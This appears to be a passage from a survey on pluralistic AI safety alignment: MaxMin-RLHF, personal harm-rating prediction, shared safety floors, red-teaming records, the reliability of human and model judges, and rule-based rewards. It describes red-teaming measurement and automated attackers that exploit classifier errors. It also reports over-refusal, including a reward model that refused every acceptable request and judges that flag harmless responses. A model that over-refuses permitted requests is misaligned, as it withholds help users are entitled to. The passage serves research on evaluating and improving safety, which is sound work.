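In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each group, then train the language model to raise whichever group's average reward is lowest at the time. If the language model's responses average 0.8 on one group's reward model and 0.3 on another's, the next update should raise the 0.3. If the second group's average later overtakes the first's, training switches to raising the first group's average.

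In a small-scale test, the language model had to satisfy preferences for positive sentiment and for short responses. After training, it produced short, highly positive sentences that satisfied both the majority and the minority, though these preferences are easy to reconcile.

A dispute over a dangerous request may have no such solution. Suppose one group values an answer at 1 and a refusal at 0, the other group values them the opposite way, and the language model can only answer or refuse. The best it can do for the worse-off group is to answer half the time, which gives each group 0.5 on average. Whether a particular user got an answer would then depend on chance. The result would be the same if the objectors were 5% of raters instead of 50%, because the rule ignores the size of each group. A partial answer worth 0.7 to both groups would be better, but the sentiment test doesn't show whether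 training would find one.

The method also treats each group as if it had one opinion. If 70% of a group wants the self-harm question refused and 30% wants it answered, the group's reward model will favour refusal, even though the 30% belong to a group that the method is supposed to protect.

### Predicting one person's ratings

Li and colleagues also used the PluriHarms scores to test whether a language model could learn one person's standard of harm. They gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 of the 150 requests and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. For comparison, they gave it the average of all the raters' scores for the same 100 requests. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

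| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| One rater's 100 scores | 0.196 |
| A written summary of that rater's values | 0.233 |
| Average scores for 100 requests | 0.254 |
| A written summary of the values behind the average scores | 0.260 |
| No examples | 0.263 |
| Random guessing, without GPT-4.1 | 0.386 |

An error of 0.196 is about 20 points on the raters' original scale of 0 to 100. Li and colleagues don't explicitly say what the 0.254 measures, but they describe calculating an error for each rater and then averaging over raters, which implies that both figures compare predictions with individuals' own scores. The result for random guessing supports this. A uniformly random guess misses a score in the middle of the scale by 0.25 on average, and a score at either end by 0.5. An average error of 0.386 therefore suggests that most of the target scores were near the ends.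 Individuals' scores could plausibly be that extreme, but the average score for a disputed request would usually be nearer the middle.

If so, the two figures can be compared directly as measures of how well each method predicts individuals, but they don't show which method is better at its own task. Suppose half the raters give a request 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8. A model that correctly predicts the average of 0.5 still misses every rater by 0.3. A model fitted to averages could therefore predict public opinion very well and still do badly on this test.

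Individual examples could also have an advantage because some people give everything higher scores than others do, and a model can learn this habit without learning anything about their values. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which shifting a toxicity model's scores by a fixed amount for each rater made its predictions of individual ratings far more accurate. Li and colleagues report no comparison with such a shift. They found that the written summary of a rater's values improved predictions less than half as much as the rater's scores did. They suggest that such summaries miss some of what drives people's judgements, but a summary of values would also miss a habit of giving high scores.

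Personal examples helped with other models too. GPT-5's error was 0.195, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4 declined to make 11% and 15% of the predictions, although they were only asked to guess a score. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, had an error of 0.403 with its yes-or-no labels, worse than random guessing. A label of 0 or 1 is far from any moderate score, and using the model's estimated probability of harm instead reduced the error to 0.364. A filter that blocks or allows requests doesn't represent anyone's judgement of borderline cases, though it may work well on clear ones.

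### From a predicted rating to a safe response

Li and colleagues predicted ratings but didn't change how a chatbot responded. To use the predictions, a developer would need a rule, such as refusing any request that the user would score above 50. If the user would score a request 60 and the prediction is 40, the chatbot answers a request that it should have refused by that user's standard. Many requests in PluriHarms are close enough to such a threshold that typical prediction errors could change whether the chatbot answers. Few users would agree to score 100 alarming requests before using a chatbot. With only 10 or 20 examples, predictions were better when the examples resembled the new request, so a short questionnaire might work best if it focused on particular topics.

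Even a perfect prediction could lead to a dangerous response. A researcher and somebody planning to hurt themselves might both give the question about self-harm in the academic literature a low score of 5. If the model predicted both scores exactly, the rule would have the chatbot answer both people. The second person's score shows what they want to read, but a safe response depends on their circumstances.

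Other projects from 2025 use different information about the user. As Li and colleagues describe them, PENGUIN tests how well language models tailor their responses to user profiles, DynaGuard filters content by rules users specify, and IntentionReasoner estimates the user's intent. A profile or an estimate of intent might help identify a person in crisis. Rules that users write could help someone who wants to avoid a distressing topic, but wouldn't protect someone who sets permissive rules because they are in danger.

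To protect people according to their circumstances, a developer must collect or infer very private information. Gârbacea's position paper on personalisation warns that a system could infer health conditions or political views from preferences that seem innocuous. It also warns that a system that knows a user's vulnerabilities could exploit them or gradually change what the user wants. A user who got used to increasingly extreme answers might start to rate them as harmless, and the system would record the change as the user's own preference.

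### What a personal standard leaves out

Gârbacea nevertheless argues for personalisation because a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style gets a model that matches none of them. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it benefits some people without making others worse off, and cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

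This is a good argument for personalising length or format, which cause more of the disagreements in MultiPref than safety refusals do. But LaMP doesn't test safety, and a harmful response can affect people outside the conversation. If a user wants help humiliating a colleague, a model that adopts the user's standard satisfies the user and makes the colleague worse off. Jury learning handles this case better, because a developer can include jurors who resemble the likely targets of abuse.

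Even people who want strict standards may gain little from standards that apply only to their own chatbots. The parent of a teenager in crisis would probably worry more about what a chatbot tells the teenager than about what it tells the parent. Setting the parent's chatbot to refuse the self-harm question wouldn't address that worry.

Unstable ratings are another problem, because a system can't learn a lasting standard from a rater who would give a different answer next week. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are relatively stable, and that a system can learn how other preferences depend on context. But the paper lists risk tolerance among the preferences that change with context, and a personal safety standard depends heavily on it. A chatbot that learned a user's risk tolerance on an ordinary day might apply it during a crisis.

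Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which limits how far a chatbot adapts to each user. The chatbot could freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail. It could adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct what it has learned about them. It must treat factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties the same way for everyone.

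The self-harm question is a sensitive topic that may involve a vulnerable user, which would allow some personalisation, but the answer could also count as safety-critical information, which would allow none. The paper is also unclear about people who accept a risk to themselves. Its summary table reserves universal treatment for content that harms third parties, but the accompanying text also applies it to content that could harm the user.

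### Finding a shared floor in preference data

A developer who wants a common minimum standard could write it down as a rule or try to infer it from people's choices. Lin and Brown (2026) try to infer it in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. They assume that people have different goals but all reject the same unsafe behaviour. If everyone dislikes that behaviour enough, they will all prefer any safe option to any unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited pooled data will also rank every safe option above every unsafe one.

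However, a pooled reward model also learns the majority's other preferences. Lin and Brown prove that it will rank every option exactly as one type of user does if that type supplies more than this share of the data:

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of options, and *m* is the smallest number of other options that this type of user ranks between any two options users disagree about. The earlier self-harm example has three responses, and permissive raters rank nothing between the full answer and the partial one. The formula gives 2/3, which is also the share of permissive raters needed for the full answer to come first. With 100 options and an *m* of 0, it gives 99%. The theorem therefore guarantees little when there are many options, although a majority could dominate at a lower share.

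Lin and Brown avoid this problem by learning several behaviours instead of a single reward. A neural network takes a set of one user's choices and infers what kind of user made them. The system then learns a suitable behaviour for each kind. For a new task, a controller switches between these behaviours and gets a reward only for doing the task. If every behaviour avoids what all the users rejected, the controller should also avoid it, even without a safety rule.

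The main tests of the method used six simulated control tasks, such as moving at a target speed without leaving a permitted area. Two versions of the method committed 2% and 3% as many safety violations as a system trained only to do the task. Their normalised task performance was 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is the performance of a method that was given the safety rule.

The language-model test was much more artificial. It had a single prompt, "Please talk about one kind of pets", and prepared responses about birds, dogs and cats. To make a response harmful, the researchers added an offensive sentence to an ordinary one. The system chose between two responses rather than writing its own. Two simulated users supplied 5,000 training comparisons, 80% from one and 20% from the other. They ranked the animals in opposite orders, but both always preferred a safe response to a harmful one. The system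 then had to follow new rankings of the animals, with no reward for avoiding harm.

A system trained only on the new rankings followed them 95% of the time and chose a harmful response in 24% of tests, or about half of the tests that included one. The system that used Lin and Brown's method never chose a harmful response and followed the rankings 75% of the time, about the most that a safe system could achieve. A safe system can follow the ranking in every test where both responses are safe (50% of tests), but in only about half of those where one is harmful (another 25%), because the higher-ranked animal is in the harmful response the rest of the time.

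The method solved a problem that the experiment's design had made easy. The two users ranked the animals in opposite orders, so for every pair, one of them agreed with the new ranking, and the controller only had to learn which user to follow. Both users also rejected every offensive sentence, so the test included no disagreement about harm. Lin and Brown acknowledge that none of their experiments used real human feedback, and that it is still unknown whether real people's choices contain a shared safety standard.

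Real labels might also damage the floor more than other parts of the system. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some labels in the control tasks, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. Safety also got worse when the network received fewer comparisons at a time from each user, because it could misclassify the less dangerous of two dangerous actions as one the user approved of. HH-RLHF could cause the same error, since it records the less harmful of two harmful responses as a win.

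### Who sets the floor

People may agree about what is dangerous and still tolerate different amounts of danger. Lin and Brown show that the shared limit, beyond which everyone objects, is then the most permissive user's limit. Suppose 1% of people would tolerate a particular harm. A random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly will. Consulting more people can therefore only make the shared limit more permissive. This limit wouldn't exclude the full answer in the self-harm example, since most raters there prefer it.

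Switching between acceptable behaviours can also exceed a limit that each behaviour stays within on its own. In an example from Lin and Brown, one behaviour has a safety cost of 1 at the first step of a task, and another has a safety cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within the total limit of 1, but a controller that uses the first behaviour and then switches to the second has a total cost of 2. Similarly, a chatbot that followed different people's standards at different points in a conversation might give several acceptable partial answers that add up to an unacceptable one.

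A developer could set a stricter floor by having the chatbot refuse a request whenever, for example, at least 20% of a jury would object to an answer. Jury learning could estimate that percentage, but the developer would still have to choose the jury and the threshold. A jury of likely victims might set a very different floor from one that resembled the chatbot's users.

A developer can still personalise a chatbot's responses after setting the minimum safety standard for all users. If the chatbot must refuse a request, some users might prefer a brief refusal and others an explanation or a suggestion of where to find help. If it may answer, it could leave out details for users who prefer not to see them. But personal settings can't resolve disagreements about whether anyone should get an answer, which are common with borderline requests.

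Gârbacea suggests setting the bounds through transparent deliberation and decisions that people can challenge, as legal systems do when citizens have different values. Public consultation on a chatbot's rules would be one way to begin. Gârbacea also asks AI companies to set and document the boundary between what a chatbot adapts and what it keeps the same for everyone. Unless people outside a company can change that boundary, the developer still sets the minimum standard for everyone.

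## Red-teaming records: who decides that a model has failed?

Developers check whether a chatbot meets a minimum standard partly by red teaming, which means trying to make it produce something unacceptable. Each attempt must then be judged on whether it succeeded. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful.

Developers also train classifiers on the verdicts, to filter a chatbot's output or guide an automated attacker, and add examples of failure to the data for the next reward model. A disputed verdict can therefore affect how a developer trains a model as well as how safe the model appears.

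### Anthropic's red team of 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released records of 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The closest earlier dataset had about 5,000 conversations. Bai and colleagues trained models for harmlessness on comparisons from the same project.

The attackers were 324 people in the United States, hired through two online job platforms. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey about their background, 94 were white, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't test whether background affected which attacks people tried or how they rated them.

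As in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, attackers used their own definition of harm to pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn. They also rated their success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, and on average reported success about 35% of the time.

To find out whether other people would agree, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. The table gives Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

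| Raters compared | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | Successful (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers only | Successful or not | 0.55 |

If raters call 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 means two of them agree on about 77% of attacks. But when one rater calls an attack successful, the other agrees only about two-thirds of the time. A different rater could therefore reject about a third of the recorded failures and record other attacks as failures instead.

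Agreement rose slightly when the researchers left out the attackers' ratings. Attackers know what they were trying to get and may count a partial answer as a success. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could discuss examples, which may have made their standards more alike. Neither group necessarily knew enough to judge technical answers. Ganguli and colleagues point out that someone without knowledge of weapons can't easily tell how harmful bomb-making instructions are.

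One of the study's main results also depended on who or what judged the attacks. By the attackers' own ratings, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. But when the researchers scored the conversations with a reward model trained on the red team's choices, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. RLHF had trained those models to score well on the same reward model, so high scores were to be expected.

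The attackers' ratings do give some independent evidence that the training data was useful. Another set of models generated 16 responses, and the reward model picked the least harmful ones to show. Attackers rated these models the hardest to break. Ganguli and colleagues suspected this was because the responses tended to be evasive, which counts as safe when calculating a success rate.

### Raters from the group under attack

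Anthropic's red teamers mostly chose their own targets and used their own definitions of harm. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave red teamers more specific instructions. Each of 225 people received a rule from a content safety policy and tried to make a chatbot break it. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target. The project collected 8,360 conversations.

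Weidinger and colleagues also changed who rated the results. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters belonged to the targeted group, because the researchers regarded lived experience as a form of expertise. To see whether group membership affected the ratings, they had people outside the group rate some conversations too. The table shows how often each kind of rater said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

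| Rule | Raters outside the group | Raters in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. For the two rules combined, the paper gives a figure of 45% for raters in the group, but both 30% and 39% for raters outside it. Since outsiders objected to 41% of conversations under each rule, their combined figure should also be about 41%. The overall gap was therefore probably four to six percentage points, not the 15 implied by the paper's text. Part of that gap may come from differences between conversations, because only 17% of them had raters from both inside and outside the group.

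The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A developer who used raters from only one group would miss some of the other's objections, even if both groups flagged the same number of conversations.

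DICES also used adversarial conversations, and dozens of people judged each one. STAR normally used two raters per conversation, who explained their verdicts in writing. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third rater read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate verdict with reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings and found that the third raters usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side.

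The procedure doesn't send a split between "probably broken" and "probably not broken" to arbitration, because the two ratings are only one step apart, even though they lead to opposite verdicts on whether the attack succeeded. When a dispute does go to arbitration, one person settles it, and another might settle it differently. Agreement across all the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for a yes-or-no verdict.

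Some of the disagreements came from gaps in the rules. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the policy, and about whether to blame the chatbot when an attacker had tricked it. A developer could settle many of these disputes at once by answering both questions in the policy, rather than having an arbitrator decide each conversation separately.

### How well model judges agree with people

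Researchers often use classifiers or model judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only 13 used human raters.

Model judges can agree with people on most outputs and still err mostly in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safety method for models that process audio, compared a judge with human raters on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement (a kappa of 0.81). The judge called 43 responses unsafe that people called safe, and made the opposite error only three times. The paper says the judge reacted to alarming topics even when the response was harmless. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people similarly overturned 11.3% of a judge's unsafe labels but fewer than 2% of its safe labels.

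*SARSteer* concludes that its success rates are too high and that it therefore, if anything, underestimates the benefit of the safety method. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method might also change the number of false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 60 responses without the method, 40 of them harmful and 20 false alarms, and 45 with it, 40 of them harmful and five false alarms. The reported success rate falls by a quarter, although the model is no safer.

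Some judges are more lenient than people. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested three judges on conversations about mental health. One, a Gemini model, scored responses to people in crisis nearly two points higher than a human rater did. Averaging the three judges' scores didn't remove the leniency. The judges agreed least on empathy (alpha 0.24), which suggests that they differed over whether a warm tone was enough. The study compared the judges with only one human rater, so it is weak evidence of how lenient they were. But together with the other two studies, it suggests that a developer can't correct all judges by making them uniformly stricter or more lenient.

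Some disagreements between LLM judges resemble disagreements between people over values or policy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the same GPT-4o-mini responses. Their assessments were closer on requests involving violence or crime than on requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. The other judges called much less of it unsafe. The researchers had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which judges people would agree with.

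A judge's consistency isn't evidence of good judgement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge kept its verdict. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own advice, never changed its safety verdict, apparently because it gave every response the same one. Another judge, Command-A, kept its verdict for 98.7% of the advice but had an alpha of only 0.09, because nearly all its verdicts were the same.

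Judges tend to agree most on obvious cases. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three judges all agreed on the four conversations in which a model had clearly complied with a harmful request. They disagreed mainly about whether a response was a flat refusal or one that acknowledged the topic. That distinction may not affect a success rate, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to reward helpful refusals.

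Human labels aren't always a reliable standard for borderline outputs. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person and one judge sorted responses into categories such as refusal, compliance and safe help. They agreed on 68.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.56. The researchers examined the 33 disagreements and concluded that both had sometimes misapplied the instructions. For example, the person had labelled an explanation about toy cars a refusal, even though it didn't decline anything.

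### Near chance on the difficult cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes a much stronger criticism. Its researchers ran several attacks on four models and used one judge to flag responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses, counting a response as harmful even if it complied only partly or its instructions wouldn't work. By the paper's counts, they still considered 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful, so about 78% of these flags were false alarms. The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, but it also says that responses become rarer as the harm score rises, which fits the counts.

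The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful didn't solve the problem. Neither did adding more judges, because on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong.

However, the sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged. It left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so the result doesn't mean that judges are close to guessing on everything. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals, which the judge always classifies correctly, and 100 difficult cases, on which it is right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%. A judge can therefore agree with people as often as the one in *SARSteer* did and still be almost useless on the cases that determine the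 success rate.

### The same outputs under different criteria

Wan and colleagues measured how the choice of evaluator affects success rates. They ran one automated attack on two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and collected 1,040 responses. Eight evaluators judged the same responses, and one of the researchers labelled them to provide a human reference. The table shows the researcher's results and those of five evaluators. The last two columns count how often each evaluator disagreed with the human labels.

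| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed | Successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench, a classifier for red teaming | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

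Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 in HarmBench's figures, but less safe in those from OpenAI's tool. The human labels show little difference between the two models. The gap in HarmBench's figures could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but the gap in the figures from OpenAI's tool probably isn't.

All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which were 11% of the total but included 39 of the 48 responses that the human rater counted as successful. The success rate therefore depended mostly on disputed cases.

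Changing the threshold for success can change an attack's measured success rate, even with the same judge. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score every response for harm from 1 to 5. If a score of 3 or more counts as a success, the attack succeeded 48 times (4.6%). If only a 5 counts, it succeeded about 14 times (1.3%). Researchers have published results using the stricter rule, so two papers could report rates that differ by more than a factor of three for identical outputs and scores.

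Even at 4.6%, where the judge's total matches the human rater's exactly, the two agree on only 32 of the 48 responses each flagged. The judge missed 16 that the human rater had counted and added 16 others. The judge's total is good enough for a developer who needs only the rate, but a third of the examples would be wrong for a developer who trained on the responses the judge flagged.

Evaluators differ partly because "success" can mean that the model did as the user asked or that its answer could cause harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as a parody. The human rater's guideline combined the two meanings. For severe requests such as weapons, agreeing and providing steps counted as success, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the text had to be capable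 of causing harm. This is a sensible compromise, but another rater could defend a different one. Wan and colleagues say that their labels are a reference point and not the truth.

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The others mostly relied on definitions from earlier work or on the standard implied by an existing classifier, judge or rating scale.

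*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the judge must measure those quantities accurately. The paper's example is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however precise the figures were. Red-teaming studies have the same problem when they allow different numbers of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both tests.

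Their framework separates the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy, so researchers can measure the judge's errors. But experts may rule differently on the most disputed outputs, as the three psychiatrists did. A researcher would then have to decide whose ruling counts before measuring those errors.

These problems matter most when results are close. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack. All eight evaluators scored it at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker one, so no reasonable change of criterion would reverse the order.

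### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

An automated attacker often gets a reward whenever a classifier labels the target model's output harmful. It has no other information about harm, so it gets the same reward for a harmless response that the classifier mislabels as for a dangerous one. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that researchers should therefore use human labels to define the unwanted behaviour before searching for prompts that produce it. They add that a ready-made classifier makes the search less useful anyway, because if it already recognised failures reliably, a developer could use it to filter the model's output.

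Casper and colleagues tested this by looking for false statements from GPT-3. They collected a varied sample of its output and had people label 20,000 statements as true or false by common knowledge, or as "neither", a label they added after reading the output and finding opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. Two people labelled each statement. They agreed on 60.5%, and on 11.7% one said "true" and the other "false". The researchers put these direct conflicts in the "neither" category, and they make up about two-thirds of it. Disputed statements therefore didn't count as false, so an attacker should have had less to gain from finding them.

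For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on CREAK, an existing set of about 11,500 true and false claims. Each classifier then guided a separate search.

| Training labels | Outputs classified as false before the search | Outputs classified as false after the search | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic or nonsensical text, with no apparent tendency to be false |
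| People's labels for GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Political text on themes common in misinformation |

A researcher who looked only at the 95% figure would have thought the CREAK search was a great success. The classifier had learned only "true" and "false", so it had no suitable label for violent text that made no factual claim, and the search was rewarded for finding such text.

The two searches differed in the source of the statements, the number of labels, and who supplied the labels. In a further test that better separates these causes, Casper and colleagues had ChatGPT relabel the same 20,000 statements with the same three options. It matched the human label on 54% of all the statements, but on only about a quarter of those that people had called false. The classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels was also easy to fool, which suggests that the human labels made a difference.

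The successful search has weaknesses too. The 74% figure relies on the classifier's own labels, and many of the printed examples are too garbled to be clearly true or false. In testing, the classifier recognised only 44% of the false statements and 19% of the "neither" ones. The researchers reply that it only had to provide a useful reward. But an attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a less accurate classifier gives it more of them to find.

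*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of the same problem in attacks on newer models. People didn't rate the outputs as more harmful as the attacks progressed. Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes, because researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any response. The paper corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that people had confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after this correction.

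### From the record back to training

A classifier's mistakes can do more damage if its labels become training data. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 40 of Llama-3's responses. A search for refusal phrases classed 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool was given only the response, and a refusal can contain an alarming word such as "bomb". If a developer used those 40 responses as examples of bad behaviour, about four-fifths of them would train the next model to avoid safe refusals. Treating parodies as failures could instead cause over-refusal, by training a model to decline harmless jokes.

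None of these newer studies trained a model on the mistaken verdicts, so they don't show how large the effect would be. A developer could remove many of the errors by having people check the flagged responses. But people also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded in Anthropic's record, so human checking isn't a complete solution.

The loop can also leave out entire kinds of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool had no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed were requests for misinformation. An attacker rewarded by that tool would have little reason to try to elicit misinformation. A developer who trained on the results would have few examples of it, and a later test with the same tool would report few such failures.

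People can have similar blind spots. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts in their record to get malicious code, although their models' training data included some computer code. Reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 topics often chose "Other", so the researchers' list didn't cover everything their red team had tried.

Checking only the flagged responses would never reveal these omissions. People would also need to read a random sample of the responses that the judge had passed, including responses to ordinary requests. This takes much more work, because if 1% of the passed responses are harmful, a rater has to read about 100 to find one.

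## Written safety policies in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots try to settle disputes like those in red teaming by writing a policy for how a model should behave. People or other models then judge responses against that policy, so the labelling is prescriptive. The policy settles some questions, such as whether a refusal may scold the user, but leaves others open.

### Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions

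OpenAI developed rule-based rewards after problems with human safety labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

Even when disagreement isn't the problem, careful labels can produce a bad reward model if the dataset lacks the right comparisons. OpenAI collected labels from people who knew its policies and had labelled similar requests for months, but the first model trained on those labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked for varied responses to each request, but hadn't said how often these should include a needless refusal. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of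 the reward model's data, but this was enough to teach it that refusing is nearly always fine. The researchers fixed the problem by manually adding bad refusals.

Rule-based rewards replace most of these labels. The developer first sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses suicidal thoughts gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings but gives no methods. A request to summarise a news story about a crime gets an answer.

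The developer then describes good and bad responses of each type with propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of a response. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "complies with at least part of the request". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

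total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

Each *φ* is a probability from the grader, and each *w* is the weight given to that probability. The table shows invented scores for three responses to a criminal request, with weights of +2 for refusing, −1 for criticising the user and −3 for complying. Every *φ* in the table is either 0 or 1.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Contribution of the rules | Total reward |
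|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | +2 | 3.0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.2 | +2 − 1 | 2.2 |
| Full instructions | 3.0 | −3 | 0.0 |

The weights come from training on about 6,700 requests, each with four responses that a language model was asked to write to a given description, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. Training penalises the weights whenever a better response doesn't outscore a worse one by at least 1 point. In the table, the polite refusal outscores the scolding one by only 0.8, so training would make the weight for criticism more negative.

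People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

Whether a response contains an apology is fairly clear, but which category a request belongs to is much more ambiguous. Under the study's example policy, the question about self-harm in the academic literature could count as neutral discussion, which the model should answer, or as a request for instructions, which it should decline. When the project's automatic labeller classed a request as acceptable, the human label matched 85% of the time. For the other 15%, a perfect grader could still have rewarded the wrong kind of response. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on the policy, and do not study how to write one.

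### Fewer refusals, more unsafe answers

The researchers compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human safety labels, and one used the rules. Members of the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
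|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of the other two columns. The rules scored best. The model trained on human labels never produced disallowed content, but it scored lower than the model with no safety training. F1 weights safety and helpfulness equally, so a developer who thinks one dangerous answer is worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

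The first column also makes the models look safer than they were on dangerous requests. Only 70 of the 353 test requests deserved a refusal, and the percentages appear to be out of all 353. If every unsafe answer came from those 70 requests, the rule-trained model answered about one in seven of them unsafely. A larger automated test gave a lower rate. It used 790 requests from real conversations that a moderation tool had flagged as unsafe. Three automated judges found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the rule-trained model's responses, and in 0.2% to 1.2% of those from the model trained on human labels.

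The developer can also adjust the balance between safety and over-refusal. Training on a larger share of requests that deserve refusal made the models safer but increased over-refusal. Setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them also generally increased over-refusal. OpenAI released the code and some example data, so outsiders can examine the method, but the figures above are the company's own.

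### Judging the answer instead of the request

Under rules of this kind, a model first decides whether to answer a request, which makes its response sensitive to wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one phrased as "tell me how". Either request could have come from a firework technician or someone building a bomb.

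For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved the main safety judgement from the request to the response. Its policy on wrongdoing prohibits responses that would meaningfully facilitate harm by materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not detailed instructions. The user's intent still matters when it is clear, so the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt somebody, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

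During reinforcement learning, one model scores a response's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

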